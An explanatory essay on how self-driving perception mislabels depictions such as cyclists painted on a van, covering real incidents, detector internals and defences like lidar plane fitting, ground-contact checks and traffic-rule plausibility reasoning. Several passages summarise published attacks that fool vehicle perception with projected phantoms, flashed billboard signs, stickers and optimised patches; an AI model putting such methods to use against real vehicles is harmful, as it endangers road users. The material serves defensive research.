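# Using traffic rules to catch misidentified objects in self-driving perception

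## The cyclists on the back of a van, and how a self-driving car sees

A self-driving car finds other road users by running software over the data from its cameras and other sensors. For each object, the software reports a detection consisting of a position, a confidence score, and a label such as "cyclist", "van" or "traffic light". Some of these labels are wrong. One way to catch a wrong label is to check it against what road users of that kind can do and normally do. Traffic law provides a ready-made description of what they normally do.

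MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded with Many Types of Sensors* (2017) shows a van with images of cyclists on its back. Image-recognition software, using data from an ordinary camera, has labelled them as real cyclists. Cognata, a firm that builds simulators where carmakers can test driving software, found the case. The trade publication EE World describes the vehicle as an SUV with the cyclists painted on it, but in both accounts the software mistook a depiction (a painted, printed or projected picture of an object) for the object itself. Detectors learn what cyclists look like from example images, so they can mistake a good picture of a cyclist for a real one.

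The image shows only an image-recognition result. No car crashed, and the magazine doesn't name the detector or give the score it assigned. A complete self-driving car might never have acted on the label, because later software combines several sensors and tracks objects over time, and many detector errors never affect braking. Danny Atsmon, Cognata's chief executive, used the image to argue for that kind of redundancy. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and radar are the usual remedy when a camera system mistakes a picture for a real object.

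The industry calls such a scene an edge case, meaning an unusual situation that software processes differently from the way a human would. Atsmon's other example, in EE World, is a wet road at night that reflects a car so well that the software counts two. A test fleet can drive for months without meeting a given edge case. EE World cites a 2016 estimate by the RAND Corporation that autonomous cars would need 11 billion test miles to show that they drive better than people, which would take 100 cars about 500 years of driving around the clock. According to Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, the company's robotaxis had driven a little over 170 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, or about 1.5 per cent of the RAND figure. Developers can add pictures of cyclists to the training data once somebody has noticed the problem, but they can't do the same for scenes that nobody has met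 yet. This is much of the appeal of a check that relies on general knowledge about roads.

### From a camera frame to the brakes

The harm a wrong label does depends on how the rest of the software uses it. These steps are easy to follow in Autoware, an open-source driving system with detailed public documentation. Its default configuration detects objects with lidar, but it can also run on cameras alone, and that is the setup most likely to mistake a picture of cyclists on a van for real ones.

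First, a neural network detects objects in the frame. Autoware's *Perception component design* lists twelve labels that a detector can give: car, truck, bus, trailer, motorcycle, bicycle, pedestrian, animal, hazard, things the car can drive over, things it can drive under, and unknown. None of these means "picture of a bicycle", so when the van is in the frame, a detector can only report a bicycle (Autoware's label for a cyclist) or ignore the picture and report just the van.

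In the message format that Autoware's *Perception* sets out, each object has an existence probability, a separate probability for each label it might have, a position, a speed and a shape. When the detector reports a cyclist on the back of the van, a high existence probability would be correct because something solid is there, even though the label is wrong.

Next, the software links the detections of one object over time into a track, which gives the object's path and speed. *Building Towards End-to-End Machine Learning Autonomy* (Sun, 2025) describes how the driverless-car company Motional manages tracks. Its software starts a track after enough positive signals and ends it when the signals have stopped for a certain time. This removes many errors that last only a frame or two. But a picture on a van travels with the van and stays the same size relative to it, so it yields as steady a track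 as a real object would.

A label can also be hard to change once a track has started. Under the default settings in Autoware's *multi_object_tracker*, a bicycle track can absorb later detections labelled bicycle, motorcycle or pedestrian, but not car or truck. If the detector reports a bicycle in one frame and a truck in the next, the truck detection goes to a different track, and the bicycle track stays unmatched until a compatible detection arrives. When two tracks overlap enough, the tracker removes the younger one. The pictured cyclist's track may therefore be removed or may outlast the van's, depending on how far away the software places each of them and which it detected first, regardless of which label makes more sense.

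Sensor fusion, which combines camera, lidar and radar data into one description of the scene, can happen before, during or after tracking. In Autoware most of it happens inside the tracker, which accepts up to twelve streams of detections and has settings for how much to rely on each. Adding a sensor does not by itself correct a label. One of the optional pipelines in Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* groups lidar points into unlabeled clusters, then gives each cluster the label of the camera detection whose outline it falls into. A wrong camera label could therefore end up on an accurate lidar measurement.

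Once the software is tracking an object, it predicts where the object will go, and the prediction depends a good deal on the label. Autoware's prediction module, *map_based_prediction*, predicts that cars, buses and trucks will follow the road, either staying in lane or changing to the left or right. If a pedestrian or bicycle moves towards a crosswalk or stops near one, the module adds a predicted path to the other side. Suppose the van is waiting at a junction beside a crosswalk. If it is labelled correctly, its predicted path runs along the lane. But the "cyclist" on its back has stopped near a crosswalk, so the module may also predict that a rider will cross the road. Other systems infer more from the label. Fortune (2016) reported that Google's project had taught its software to recognise cyclists' hand signals and remember them as a sign of a coming turn, but an outstretched arm in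 a picture doesn't mean the van will turn.

Planning turns these predictions into a path and a speed. Autoware's *Planning component design* describes a cruise function that follows a vehicle ahead in the same lane at a safe distance. Autoware's *Road User Stop* documents a separate module for people on or near the road. When an operator switches this module on, its default settings make the car stop for pedestrians and bicycles but not for motorcycles or unknown objects. It aims to stop the car five metres short. The module considers objects up to a metre to the side of the car's planned path, requires a detection to last only a tenth of a second, and retains an object for two seconds after losing it. A brief run of wrong frames could therefore make the car start braking behind a van it should follow.

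Milder responses also depend on the label. Autoware's *Obstacle Slow Down* module reduces speed when the car passes close to something. It uses a minimum speed for the smallest sideways gap and a maximum speed for the largest, and interpolates linearly between them. Developers can set both speeds and both gaps separately for pedestrians, bicycles and cars, and for moving and stationary objects. If they have set wider gaps for bicycles, a car overtaking the parked van would slow down more than it would for the van alone.

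Autoware's planner also receives the raw positions of obstacles, without labels, and uses them for emergency stops. This makes it less risky to correct labels automatically. Removing the label "cyclist" from the back of a van should still leave a van, or at least a solid obstacle. A correction that deleted the object altogether would be a much worse mistake than the wrong label.

Autoware's chain of separate modules is a fairly traditional design. Commercial systems have moved much of the work into large neural networks but have kept the list of objects. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that developers can train as a whole, but which still produces explicit objects and their attributes along the way, partly so that other software can check correctness and safety while the car drives. One part of the network fuses camera, lidar and radar data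 quickly. Another, a vision-language model, uses camera images to interpret rare scenes, such as a vehicle on fire ahead. A separate onboard layer then verifies the path that the network generates. A check based on traffic rules needs labelled objects, because a system that turned pixels directly into steering commands would have no "cyclist" label to question.

### False positives and false negatives

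The pictured cyclist is a false positive, a detection of something that is not there. A false negative is a real object that the software misses or discards. Both can be dangerous, but false negatives are worse because the car may not brake for a person. A false positive can make the car brake for no reason, which annoys passengers and may surprise the driver behind.

A detector gives each candidate object a confidence score, and the software keeps those that reach a threshold. The simplest way to get rid of false positives is to raise that threshold. In Autoware, it is 0.2 for the camera-only detector BEVDet and 0.35 for the basic lidar detector. The designers had planned a high threshold for camera-only detection to reduce the effect of false positives, but version 2.0.0 does not apply one.

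Suppose the picture on the van scores 0.6. A threshold of 0.65 removes it, but also removes every real cyclist who scores less than 0.65, and these tend to be riders who are far away, badly lit or half hidden behind a parked car. The picture may be large, sharp and in full view, so there is no reason to expect it to score lower than they do. Lowering the threshold brings the real riders back, along with more pictures, reflections and oddly shaped bushes. For a given detector, moving the threshold can only reduce missed cyclists by adding false detections, or the reverse.

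Cyclists are a bad class for that exchange, because detectors have tended to miss them more often than cars. Fairley reported in *The Self-Driving Car's Bicycle Problem* (2017) that Deep3DBox, then among the best camera-based detectors, found 89 per cent of the cars in a standard benchmark but only 74 per cent of the bicycles. It correctly estimated which way the object was facing for over 88 per cent of the cars and 59 per cent of the bicycles. These figures are old, and commercial systems with more data and more sensors were already doing better at the time. But the causes of the gap remain. Bicycles are small, they vary a lot in appearance, and people hang things on them.

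The tradeoff between false positives and missed riders is unavoidable only when the system relies on the score alone. Information that separates pictures from riders, regardless of how much either looks like a cyclist, could remove false positives without missing as many real people. Two examples are depth and what the object appears to be doing.

### What a label implies

The software knows an object's position and gets its speed and direction from its track, so the label "cyclist" implies that a person is riding a bicycle here, at this speed, in this direction. Under traffic law, some of these claims are ordinary and others are odd. Suppose the van joins a motorway and accelerates to 100 km/h. If the label is right, several people are cycling at 100 km/h on a road where, in most countries, bicycles are banned, all keeping a constant distance from the back of the same van. If the object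 is part of the van, nothing unusual is happening. The detector's score is the same as it was in town, but there is now a good reason to doubt the label. In *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply reasoning of this general kind to traffic lights and obstacles, and recommend it for abnormal scenes where developers have too few examples to train a network.

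The motorway example combines kinds of knowledge that deserve different levels of confidence. A definitional constraint is true by the meaning of the labels. For example, a traffic light cannot turn left, because it is a fixed signal. If a track with that label turns left at a junction, the label or the track is wrong, and no further facts about traffic could change that.

A physical constraint is a limit set by nature or by how something is built. For example, an ordinary cyclist cannot hold 100 km/h on a level road. Such constraints are nearly as firm as definitions, but applying them requires a measurement, which may be wrong. Autoware's tracker already uses one. By default, it does not add a detection to a bicycle track if the detected object covers more than 2.5 square metres of ground, regardless of how the object looks on camera.

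A behavioural rule is a legal rule on what road users must or must not do, such as the rule that keeps bicycles off motorways. These rules justify less confidence, because people sometimes break them. A cyclist on a motorway is surprising but possible, and is in more danger than most. A program can still use such a rule if it allows for exceptions. For example, Autoware's prediction module has an optional setting that caps the predicted speed of vehicles that are speeding up, by default at one and a half times the speed limit.

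## Why camera detectors take pictures for real objects

The software that reported cyclists on the back of a van used only an ordinary camera, which doesn't record distance. A point X metres to the side of the camera, Y metres above it and Z metres ahead appears in the image at x = fX/Z and y = fY/Z, where f is the focal length in pixels. Doubling both an object's size and its distance leaves its image unchanged. For *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018) filmed streets in 31 European cities with a windscreen camera. In their footage, a person 1.7 metres tall and 25 metres away is about 100 pixels high. An 85-centimetre picture of a person on a van 12.5 metres away would have the same height in pixels. Software that estimates distance by assuming a normal body height would place the pictured person 25 metres ahead, on the far side of the van.

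A photograph of a rider is already a flat projection, with the shading, folds in the clothes and foreshortening that a camera would have recorded from the real rider. A second camera that views the photograph roughly head-on therefore records nearly the same pattern of pixels. Mannion's (2019) survey of pedestrian and cyclist detection, *Vulnerable road user detection*, lists limited depth perception as a weakness of single cameras.

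Lost depth can't be the whole explanation. People looking at the photograph of the van also have only one flat image, yet they see at once that the cyclists are part of the van because it surrounds them. The image contains the clues, but whether a detector uses them depends on how it scores an image and what its developers trained it to do.

### How a detector scores a region

Faster R-CNN, the detector that did best in the tests by Braun and colleagues, works in two stages. The first lays boxes of many sizes and shapes over the image and keeps those that seem to contain something. The second uses the network's features for each remaining box to score every class and adjust the box's edges. It classifies each box independently, so it can give one box a high score for "van" and a smaller box inside it a high score for "cyclist", with no penalty for the unlikely combination. At the end, the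 software discards any box that overlaps heavily with a higher-scoring one, but it does this to avoid reporting one person twice.

The network can draw on a much larger area of the image than the box, so it could in principle learn that a rider framed by the back of a van is a picture. But training rewards the network for reproducing the boxes that human annotators drew, and real riders presumably far outnumber pictures of riders in street footage. A network that goes by the rider's appearance alone therefore gets nearly all of these cases right and gains little by learning the exception. The score mainly reflects how much something looks like a person, though it must still reach the threshold for the object to count as a detection. Stockholm University's *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024) slightly overstates this when it says that driving systems count every human-shaped blob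 in the video as a pedestrian.

### What annotators mark as a person

The exception becomes harder to learn if annotators mark pictures of people as people. The Purdue CAM2 Project's *CAM2 Image Labeling Guidelines* tell annotators to label objects in pictures, posters and signs if they are photorealistic, but not if they are cartoons or symbols. Under that rule, detecting the cyclists pictured on the back of the van is correct. The rule is reasonable for a general collection of images, because a good photograph of a bicycle on a poster still shows what bicycles look like, but it is a bad rule for a self-driving car, because the car will brake for the pictured objects.

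Annotators can also leave pictures unmarked, so training treats them as background and penalises the network for scoring them highly, or they can give them a separate class. Braun and colleagues did the latter for depictions, such as large posters, and for reflections, such as those in shop windows.

The same study offers some indirect evidence of how much these choices matter. The researchers deliberately damaged their annotations, retrained the detector, and measured the share of pedestrians it missed, averaged over nine settings that ranged from one false positive per hundred images to one per image. With the original annotations, the miss rate was 9.4 per cent. Adding one false "pedestrian" box at a random place for every five real ones made no difference. The miss rate rose to 12.7 per cent when they instead added one false box for every ten real ones, placed around things that an early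 version of another detector had wrongly scored highly as pedestrians. These lookalikes were not only posters, but the result suggests that marking convincing pictures as people would do much more harm than ordinary carelessness.

Leaving objects unmarked can also make a detector less accurate. When the researchers deleted a quarter of the boxes, so that training could treat real people as background, the miss rate rose to 11.7 per cent. Training on a quarter less data gave a miss rate of about 10.0 per cent, so most of the increase came from contradictory examples. An unmarked poster creates a similar contradiction, because the network has to give it a low score even though it looks almost the same as a real person, who should get a high one. Unless the network uses the surroundings to tell them apart, it may give some real people low scores too.

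A separate class for depictions might avoid this. Braun and colleagues proposed one but didn't test it. They were optimistic because of a result on riders. When they penalised the detector for calling a cyclist a pedestrian, training it on riders as an extra class reduced the miss rate for pedestrians from 11.0 to 10.3 per cent. Pictures are likely to be harder. The dataset contains nearly 20,000 riders, and a rider looks different from somebody on foot, whereas a life-size photograph of a pedestrian may differ from a real pedestrian only in its surroundings.

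Annotation also affects which errors show up in a benchmark. Braun and colleagues counted a detection on a poster as an error because they had driving in mind, but noted that other users of the data could easily choose to ignore such detections. A detector could then mistake every poster of a person for a real person without lowering its score.

### How often pictures fool a detector

EuroCity Persons contains more than 238,200 marked people in over 47,300 images, enough for a study of errors. The researchers first looked at a setting that produced 0.3 false positives per image, about the level at which good detectors of the time found roughly 90 per cent of pedestrians. The main things Faster R-CNN mistook for real people were clothes, depictions and reflections.

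Braun and colleagues then varied the confidence threshold so that false positives ranged from six per image to one per 250 images. At the loosest threshold, about 60 per cent of the false positives were localisation errors, meaning boxes that touched a real person or marked region but were misplaced or duplicated. This fell to about 40 per cent at the strictest threshold, while the share due to depictions and reflections grew. They plot that share as a curve and don't give a single percentage, but they describe depictions and reflections as among the hardest errors to deal with.

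The share grows because raising the threshold removes other errors faster than it removes pictures. Pictures therefore tend to get high scores, so raising the threshold is a poor way to get rid of them. About three quarters of the false positives at the 0.3 setting were less than 80 pixels high, but pictures and reflections also produced high-scoring errors above that size. A person 80 pixels high in this footage would be about 31 metres away, close enough to affect braking. Even at the strict setting, false positives would be frequent for a car. The camera recorded 20 frames a second, so one false positive per 250 images averages out at one every 12.5 seconds, although a poster would probably cause a run of them as the car went past.

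These figures describe detectors from 2018 and earlier. A year later, Mannion named the same causes of error: reflections, clothes in shop windows and large advertisements with people in them. In *bAdvertisement*, Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022) showed a ResNet-based detector labelling people in a bus advertisement as pedestrians, and another detector doing the same with a billboard. They present one image of each, which shows that the error still occurred but not how common it was.

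They also tested the Mobileye 630 PRO, a commercial camera that fits on the windscreen of an existing car and warns the driver through a small display but doesn't control the car. On a closed road, the researchers projected traffic signs onto a white screen and drove towards it at about 25 km/h. The device accepted the signs in their true colours and in colours that no real traffic sign has. It also accepted signs projected onto the leaves of a tree. Nassi and colleagues conclude that it classifies signs by shape and ignores colour and context. The evidence on colour is fairly direct, but the evidence on context is thinner, since the tree test shows only that one very odd setting wasn't enough to make the device reject a sign.

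In the last test, the researchers fixed a printed lottery advertisement to the back of a car and followed it round a closed car park. The device reported a speed limit of 30 km/h in one run and 50 km/h in another. They had altered the advertisement to produce the 30, but the 50 was one of the winning numbers in the original. An ordinary advertisement could therefore have caused the same error by accident.

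Neither study gives an error rate for the cars of 2026. Most of what is known about commercial vehicles on public roads comes from incidents, which show that the error happens but give little indication of how often.

### Incidents on public roads

The best-documented case is a crash in China. In May 2024, the carmaker Li Auto admitted that the driver-assistance system of an L9 Pro had mistaken a truck pictured on a billboard for a real one (Wu, 2024, *Smart Driving Error Led to Rear-End Shunt, China's Li Auto Says*). The car braked hard on a motorway in Hubei province, and the vehicle behind ran into it. Carscoops gives the L9's initial speed as 77 km/h. The airbags went off and the owner had slight injuries to the hands and face, according to 海峡都市报's *误把广告牌当真车 高速紧急刹车致后车追尾* (2024). The police held the owner of the L9 fully responsible.

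Li Auto's customer service told the newspaper that this model recognises obstacles with cameras and millimetre-wave radar, but Carscoops lists a lidar above the windscreen. If Carscoops is right, the case is a failure of sensor fusion as well as of the camera. Either way, the car had a second kind of sensor, and it didn't prevent the braking.

The company had a similar problem a year earlier, when an L7 made an emergency stop for a picture of a runner on a billboard, whom the newspaper identifies as the sprinter Su Bingtian. An engineer who develops automated driving told 海峡都市报 that such errors are quite common in driver assistance, and that checking an object's height above the ground would rule some of them out.

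A better-known story is much harder to verify. In early 2026, John McDermid, a software expert at the University of York who advises the government on autonomous vehicles, described a driverless car that made an emergency stop beside a bus. The bus carried a life-size advertisement for the film *The Man from U.N.C.L.E.*, and the car's software mistook the actors for people in the road. McDermid told the Daily Telegraph that "to an AI, it was human beings", and warned that such sudden stops could surprise human drivers behind.

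Other outlets retold the Telegraph's story. DM News' *Driverless Car Slams Brakes After Mistaking Bus Advert for Pedestrians* mentions no injuries and names no company, place or date. Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad* attributes the stop to Waymo in its headline, but says further down that McDermid didn't name the company or say when it happened. The advertised film came out in 2015, and Google's self-driving project only took the name Waymo in December 2016. If the advertisement was current, the car was probably an experimental vehicle from about 2015, whoever built it. The story is plausible, given what Nassi and colleagues found with a bus advertisement, but it isn't good evidence about 2026 robotaxis.

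Camera detectors sometimes mistake one object for another that it only vaguely resembles. OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* (2020) describes a car that stopped for a restaurant's roadside logo. Nassi and colleagues mention another Tesla that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light and tried to slow down. Neither the logo nor the moon is a picture of the object the software reported, so a depiction class in the training data might not have covered them.

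Advertisements may also interfere with perception less directly. On 26 October 2026, a Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn on a red light and collided with a city bus, whose driver had braked sharply. Up to nine passengers were injured, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. Starship attributed the misread signal to night-time lighting, the alignment of the signals and an illuminated advertisement. It isn't clear that the robot mistook anything in the advertisement for a green light, and glare would be a different problem from mistaking a picture for a real object.

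### Accident, deception and optimised patterns

Nobody put up the billboard in Hubei to stop a car, but other people have tried to stop cars on purpose. In 2024, Jason Carr of Arizona stood near the edge of a road in a T-shirt with a large stop sign on it, and Waymo robotaxis stopped. CarExpert reports that they drove on when Carr walked away or hid the shirt. Some viewers objected that the cars had stopped for a pedestrian in the road, so Carr repeated the test from the footpath, and the cars stopped in three out of four attempts. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* classes the episode as a hazard because no harm resulted.

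Four attempts are very few, and a cautious car might slow down for anyone standing that close to the road. But cars moved off when Carr hid the shirt, even though he was still there, which suggests that the sign mattered.

Checking whether an object is flat would expose the cyclists pictured on the van, but not a printed stop sign, because a real stop sign is also a flat print. Size, mounting and location are better clues. A traffic rule could use them, for example by requiring a stop sign to stand still beside a junction. The rule would need an exception for school crossing guards, who hold up stop signs that drivers must obey. A robotaxi therefore has some reason to stop for a person displaying a stop sign.

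Researchers have staged more dangerous versions. Nassi and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a stop sign appeared for a split second in an advertisement on a digital billboard, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. Like the T-shirt, the billboard showed a recognisable picture of a real sign, which was deceptive because of where and when it appeared.

Unlike a photograph of a cyclist, some patterns are tuned by computer to change the output of a particular neural network, so they needn't resemble anything. Nassi and colleagues review attacks in which road stickers steered a Tesla towards oncoming traffic, and signs with negligible changes misled a driver-assistance system from the supplier Harman. *Natural Adversaries* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites patches on the vehicle ahead that corrupt distance estimates, and an altered traffic cone that both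 camera and lidar detectors failed to report. Most of these attacks require access to the network's inner workings, and such patterns are unlikely to arise by chance.

These differences affect what a check based on traffic law can catch. An advertiser chooses a picture without considering what its subject could legally do at that spot, so an accidental depiction often implies something strange, such as a cyclist at motorway speed. Someone trying to deceive a car can choose a place where the false label makes sense. For example, a fake 30 km/h sign breaks no rule on a street where 30 is a normal limit. If an optimised pattern makes the detector miss a real object, as with the cone, there is no label to check.

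### Solid objects with the wrong label

Some mislabelled objects are ordinary things rather than pictures or patterns. Sun and colleagues built TrashFuzz, a program that searches for arrangements of ordinary street furniture that confuse a self-driving system. They ran it in a simulator on version 7.0 of Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's driving system. The arrangements had to obey twelve placement rules, taken mainly from Singapore's official guidance on streets and trees and from waste companies' instructions. For example, bins had to be at least half a metre apart and couldn't block the footpath.

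Apollo mistook bins for pedestrians, bicycles and vehicles, and sometimes merged two bins that stood close together into a single vehicle. It never ignored any of the five kinds of bin in the test, but it did ignore fire hydrants, trees and bus-stop poles. The errors lasted for many frames, so the simulated car would wait for a bin it had mistaken for a pedestrian. In a smaller test in another simulator, an older release of Autoware mistook a bin, a mailbox and a pine tree for pedestrians and a parasol for a bicycle, at least in some positions.

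Across all the arrangements, Apollo broke 15 of the 24 Chinese traffic laws that the simulator could test. Sun and colleagues divided these laws into 82 separate ways of breaking them, and Apollo broke them in 7 of these ways on average with no added objects and 19.75 with seven objects. In most cases the car hesitated or failed to move off. In one, an arrangement of bins overloaded the part of the software that detects traffic lights, and Apollo misidentified a red light as green. All of these tests used simulated cameras and lidar, and bins on a real street may cause fewer errors or different ones.

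The bins differ from the van because they are solid objects standing on the ground, so measuring their distance won't show that the label "pedestrian" is wrong. Traffic law doesn't help much either, because a person may stand on the pavement for as long as they like. It helps more when Apollo detects two bins as a single vehicle, because parking on the pavement is illegal in many places. But drivers park there anyway, so the law would give only a weak reason to doubt the label.

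## What depth, motion and other sensors can settle first

The cyclists on the back of the van differ from real ones in ways that a car can measure without any knowledge of traffic law. They are flat, their wheels hang above the road, and they never move relative to the van. A developer would want to check for these differences first, because a measured distance is usually better evidence than an expectation about how cyclists behave.

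### Flatness

If a real cyclist is riding a metre behind a van, lidar returns from the rider's back are at least a metre closer than returns from the van's doors, so the measured distance jumps at the rider's outline. If the cyclist is a picture on the doors, the returns inside and outside the outline lie on one flat surface. A program can tell the two apart by fitting a plane to the lidar points in and around a camera detection and checking whether the plane continues past the edge of the detected cyclist.

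*Plane estimation for contextual awareness* (Ferguson, Silver and Murveit, 2019), a Waymo patent, describes a test of this kind for stop signs. When the car's camera detects a stop sign, the software looks up its location on a detailed map. If the map shows no sign there, the software treats the sign as temporary and must determine whether it applies. It places a three-dimensional box, somewhat larger than the sign, around it and examines the laser points inside. If the points form a plane that extends beyond the sign's edge, the car ignores the sign; otherwise, it obeys it. The software's confidence that the sign doesn't apply is higher when the plane is closer to the sign's face and extends further beyond its edge.

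A temporary sign that drivers must obey is nearly always held in someone's hand, mounted on a small stand, or sticking out at right angles from a school bus. A sign against a large flat surface is more likely to be folded away on the bus, printed on a billboard, or reflected in something shiny.

This test might not have stopped the robotaxis in Arizona from obeying a sign printed on a T-shirt, because a person's chest extends only slightly beyond a large printed sign. The patent gives no error rates and doesn't show that Waymo's cars use the method.

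A car without lidar can get some of the same information from its own movement. As the car drives forward, nearby things shift across the image faster than distant ones. A real rider shifts differently from the van behind, while a picture of a rider shifts with the surface around it.

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) used this effect to defend against projected images, which they call phantoms. In the same study, a Tesla stopped for a stop sign that flashed up on a digital billboard. They also projected a pedestrian onto a closed road in front of a Tesla Model X, which slowed from about 29 to 23 km/h even though its radar and ultrasonic sensors had nothing solid to detect. A second sensor is therefore no help unless the software lets it override the camera, and designers have good reason to be reluctant to allow this, because sometimes only the camera has detected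 a real person.

Their defence, GhostBusters, uses only the camera. Four small neural networks each examine one aspect of a detected road sign. The first checks whether a sign belongs in the surroundings, which it receives with the sign masked out. The second checks for surfaces that no real sign has, such as bricks or leaves. The third examines brightness, and the fourth how parts of the image shift between frames. A fifth network combines their results. With the threshold set so that it rejected no real signs in the test images, GhostBusters caught 99.4 per cent of the phantoms. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6 per cent.

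These figures are impressive, but the problem is narrow. The researchers filmed at night, tested only road signs, and projected the phantoms onto nine surfaces. A print on a van doesn't glow like a projection, so the brightness network would probably help little in daylight. The network that examines shifts between frames should do better with a cyclist than with a sign, but the researchers didn't test that.

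### Contact with the ground

Pedestrians and cyclists should be on the ground, and Mannion suggests using this to remove some false positives. Lidar makes the test simple. If it measures the van as 12.5 metres away, the software can calculate how high the pictured wheels are above the road.

A camera has to infer an object's height. On a flat road, a point on the ground at distance Z appears fh/Z pixels below the horizon, where f is the focal length, as before, and h is the camera's height. The position of a detection's bottom edge therefore gives one estimate of distance, and the detection's size gives another. The two estimates agree for a real person standing on the road.

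The 85-centimetre picture of a person from the previous section, on a van 12.5 metres away, looks the same size as a full-grown person 25 metres away. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the road and the pictured feet are 1.1 metres above it, the feet appear as high in the image as those of someone standing on the road about 47 metres away (12.5 × 1.5 / (1.5 − 1.1)). A person 25 metres away would have to be floating for their feet to appear that high, which is good reason to doubt the label.

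But if the pictured feet are 75 centimetres above the road, the second estimate is also 25 metres and the picture passes the check. A half-size picture whose feet are at half the camera's height produces the same image as a full-size person at twice the distance. Whether a single camera can catch the mistake this way therefore depends on how high the picture was placed.

Even then, the scene is inconsistent, because a person 25 metres away would be on the far side of the van, which should hide them. A program that tracks both objects can check for this.

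The ground test also has exceptions. Hills introduce errors into the calculation. A parked car can hide a real pedestrian's feet, and some real people are off the ground, such as refuse collectors on the back step of a lorry. A life-size advertisement on a bus may reach nearly to the road, and the image of a pedestrian that Nassi, Mirsky and their colleagues projected was on the road itself.

### Size, speed and degrees of belief

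*A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch, 2020) combines the check for hidden objects with several others. Geissler and colleagues designed the method for roadside radars, lidars and cameras that supply data to automated cars. Each sensor sends a list of tracks with each object's position, velocity, size and heading, the measurement uncertainty, and the track's status, including whether the sensor is still detecting the object or only extrapolating its path. The tracks don't need labels, because some sensors can't classify objects reliably. The method therefore checks whether an object exists, and uses only its size as an indication of its type.

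For each sensor, the program divides its belief among three possibilities: the object exists, it doesn't exist, or the sensor can't tell. This comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of combining evidence that keeps ignorance separate from disbelief. The program calculates two products of factors between 0 and 1:

- *a* combines general trust in the sensor, whether the object is in its field of view, and whether another object should be hiding it.
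- *b* combines the strength of the track, the object's distance from the road, and whether its measurements are physically possible.

The belief that the object exists is *ab*, the belief that it doesn't is *a*(1 − *b*), and the remainder, 1 − *a*, is "unknown". If a van should be blocking the view of the object, *a* drops to zero and the report isn't evidence either way. If the object is impossibly large, *b* drops and the report becomes evidence that the object doesn't exist.

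The physical limits are loose: 5 metres wide, 5 metres high, 25 metres long, 3 metres above the road and 80 metres per second. The factor for distance from the road, exp(−D/3.5), is stricter. D is the distance in metres to the nearest stretch of road, so an object 3.5 metres away keeps only 37 per cent of its value. That suits a motorway, but it could penalise a real pedestrian on a wide pavement.

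The program then combines the sensors' readings. If a sensor should have detected the object but didn't, that counts as evidence against the object, while a sensor with a blocked view has no effect.

The next check is the most relevant to the van. Geissler and colleagues treat anything less than 2 metres long and 2 metres wide as a possible vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. If such an object is moving faster than 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the program moves all the belief that the object exists into "unknown".

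For example, suppose the combined beliefs are 0.90 for "exists", 0.05 for "doesn't exist" and 0.05 for "unknown". The program calculates the probability of existence by adding half the "unknown" belief to the "exists" belief, which gives 0.925. If the object then fails the size-and-speed check, the beliefs become 0, 0.05 and 0.95, and the probability falls to 0.475, which makes the object doubtful, but the program hasn't deleted it.

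This caution is sensible because a motorcycle, usually a little over 2 metres long, could seem small enough to fail the check at motorway speed when another vehicle partly hides it. Geissler and colleagues expect such errors to be brief. A picture of a cyclist on a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h would also fail if the camera reports it as a separate small object. At 50 km/h in town it would pass, although few real cyclists go that fast on a level road. Using the label would allow a much lower maximum speed for cyclists, but the check would then depend on the label it is supposed to test.

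The researchers tested the whole method in two simulations based on real roadside projects. The first was a 600-metre stretch of German motorway with twelve radars. When they turned one radar by a few degrees, the average probability of existence fell noticeably in the roughly 100 metres it covered. When they made one radar accept tracks on weaker evidence, it reported more objects that weren't there, and the probability fell again because the neighbouring radars couldn't confirm them.

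The second simulation was of a city junction and included cyclists and pedestrians. The researchers gave one of the two lidars a blind spot, as if mud had covered part of it. When the blind spot was large enough, the probability of existence fell in the middle of the junction, and the affected lidar missed more of the objects that the other detected.

These results show that the checks can reveal a faulty sensor once enough traffic has passed. They provide little evidence about whether the checks can catch a single picture of a cyclist, because the simulations contained no pictures and the researchers didn't measure what the size-and-speed check contributed. The researchers mention checking whether paths follow traffic rules as a possible addition.

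### Moving like the label

A picture on a van moves only with the van. If the software tracks both the van and the cyclist, it can divide the sideways distance between them by the van's width, both measured in the image. For a picture viewed from behind, this ratio stays nearly constant. A real cyclist wobbles, and falls back when the van accelerates. A few seconds of ordinary driving should be enough to tell them apart, but the test doesn't work while the van is waiting at a red light, because a real cyclist waiting behind it is also still. The test would also mistake the refuse collectors on the back of the lorry for pictures, so it would be reckless to ignore a person on this evidence alone. The evidence for a picture is much stronger if lidar also shows a flat surface.

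A more general approach is to learn how each kind of road user moves. Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, trained a neural network to predict an object's class from the boxes that a tracker draws around it in successive frames. The network gets each box's position, height and width, but none of the pixels inside. Their program, PercepGuard, raises an alarm if the prediction differs from the detector's label.

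PercepGuard needs about five frames. The researchers put this at 0.17 seconds for a camera that records 30 frames a second, but their training videos had only five frames a second, so the same number of frames covered nearly a second of movement. On ordinary traffic, PercepGuard raised a false alarm for about 5 per cent of objects.

Their road test resembles the case of the van. They mounted a 40-inch monitor on the back of a pickup truck, displayed ordinary photographs of people and stop signs, and filmed the monitor from a car behind. In other runs they used a projector. The detector accepted the people on the monitor as real in 63.2 per cent of attempts, and PercepGuard caught 83.3 per cent of those. These percentages fit ten catches out of twelve, so the sample was small. PercepGuard caught all the projected people and all the stop signs that the detector accepted. It caught 43 of 45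 attacks overall, including those with computer-optimised patterns.

Both misses happened when the vehicles were moving at about 3 km/h, a normal walking speed. Cyclists would be harder, because they can keep up with slow city traffic for minutes at a time. The training data included bicycles, but the road test didn't include pictures of cyclists.

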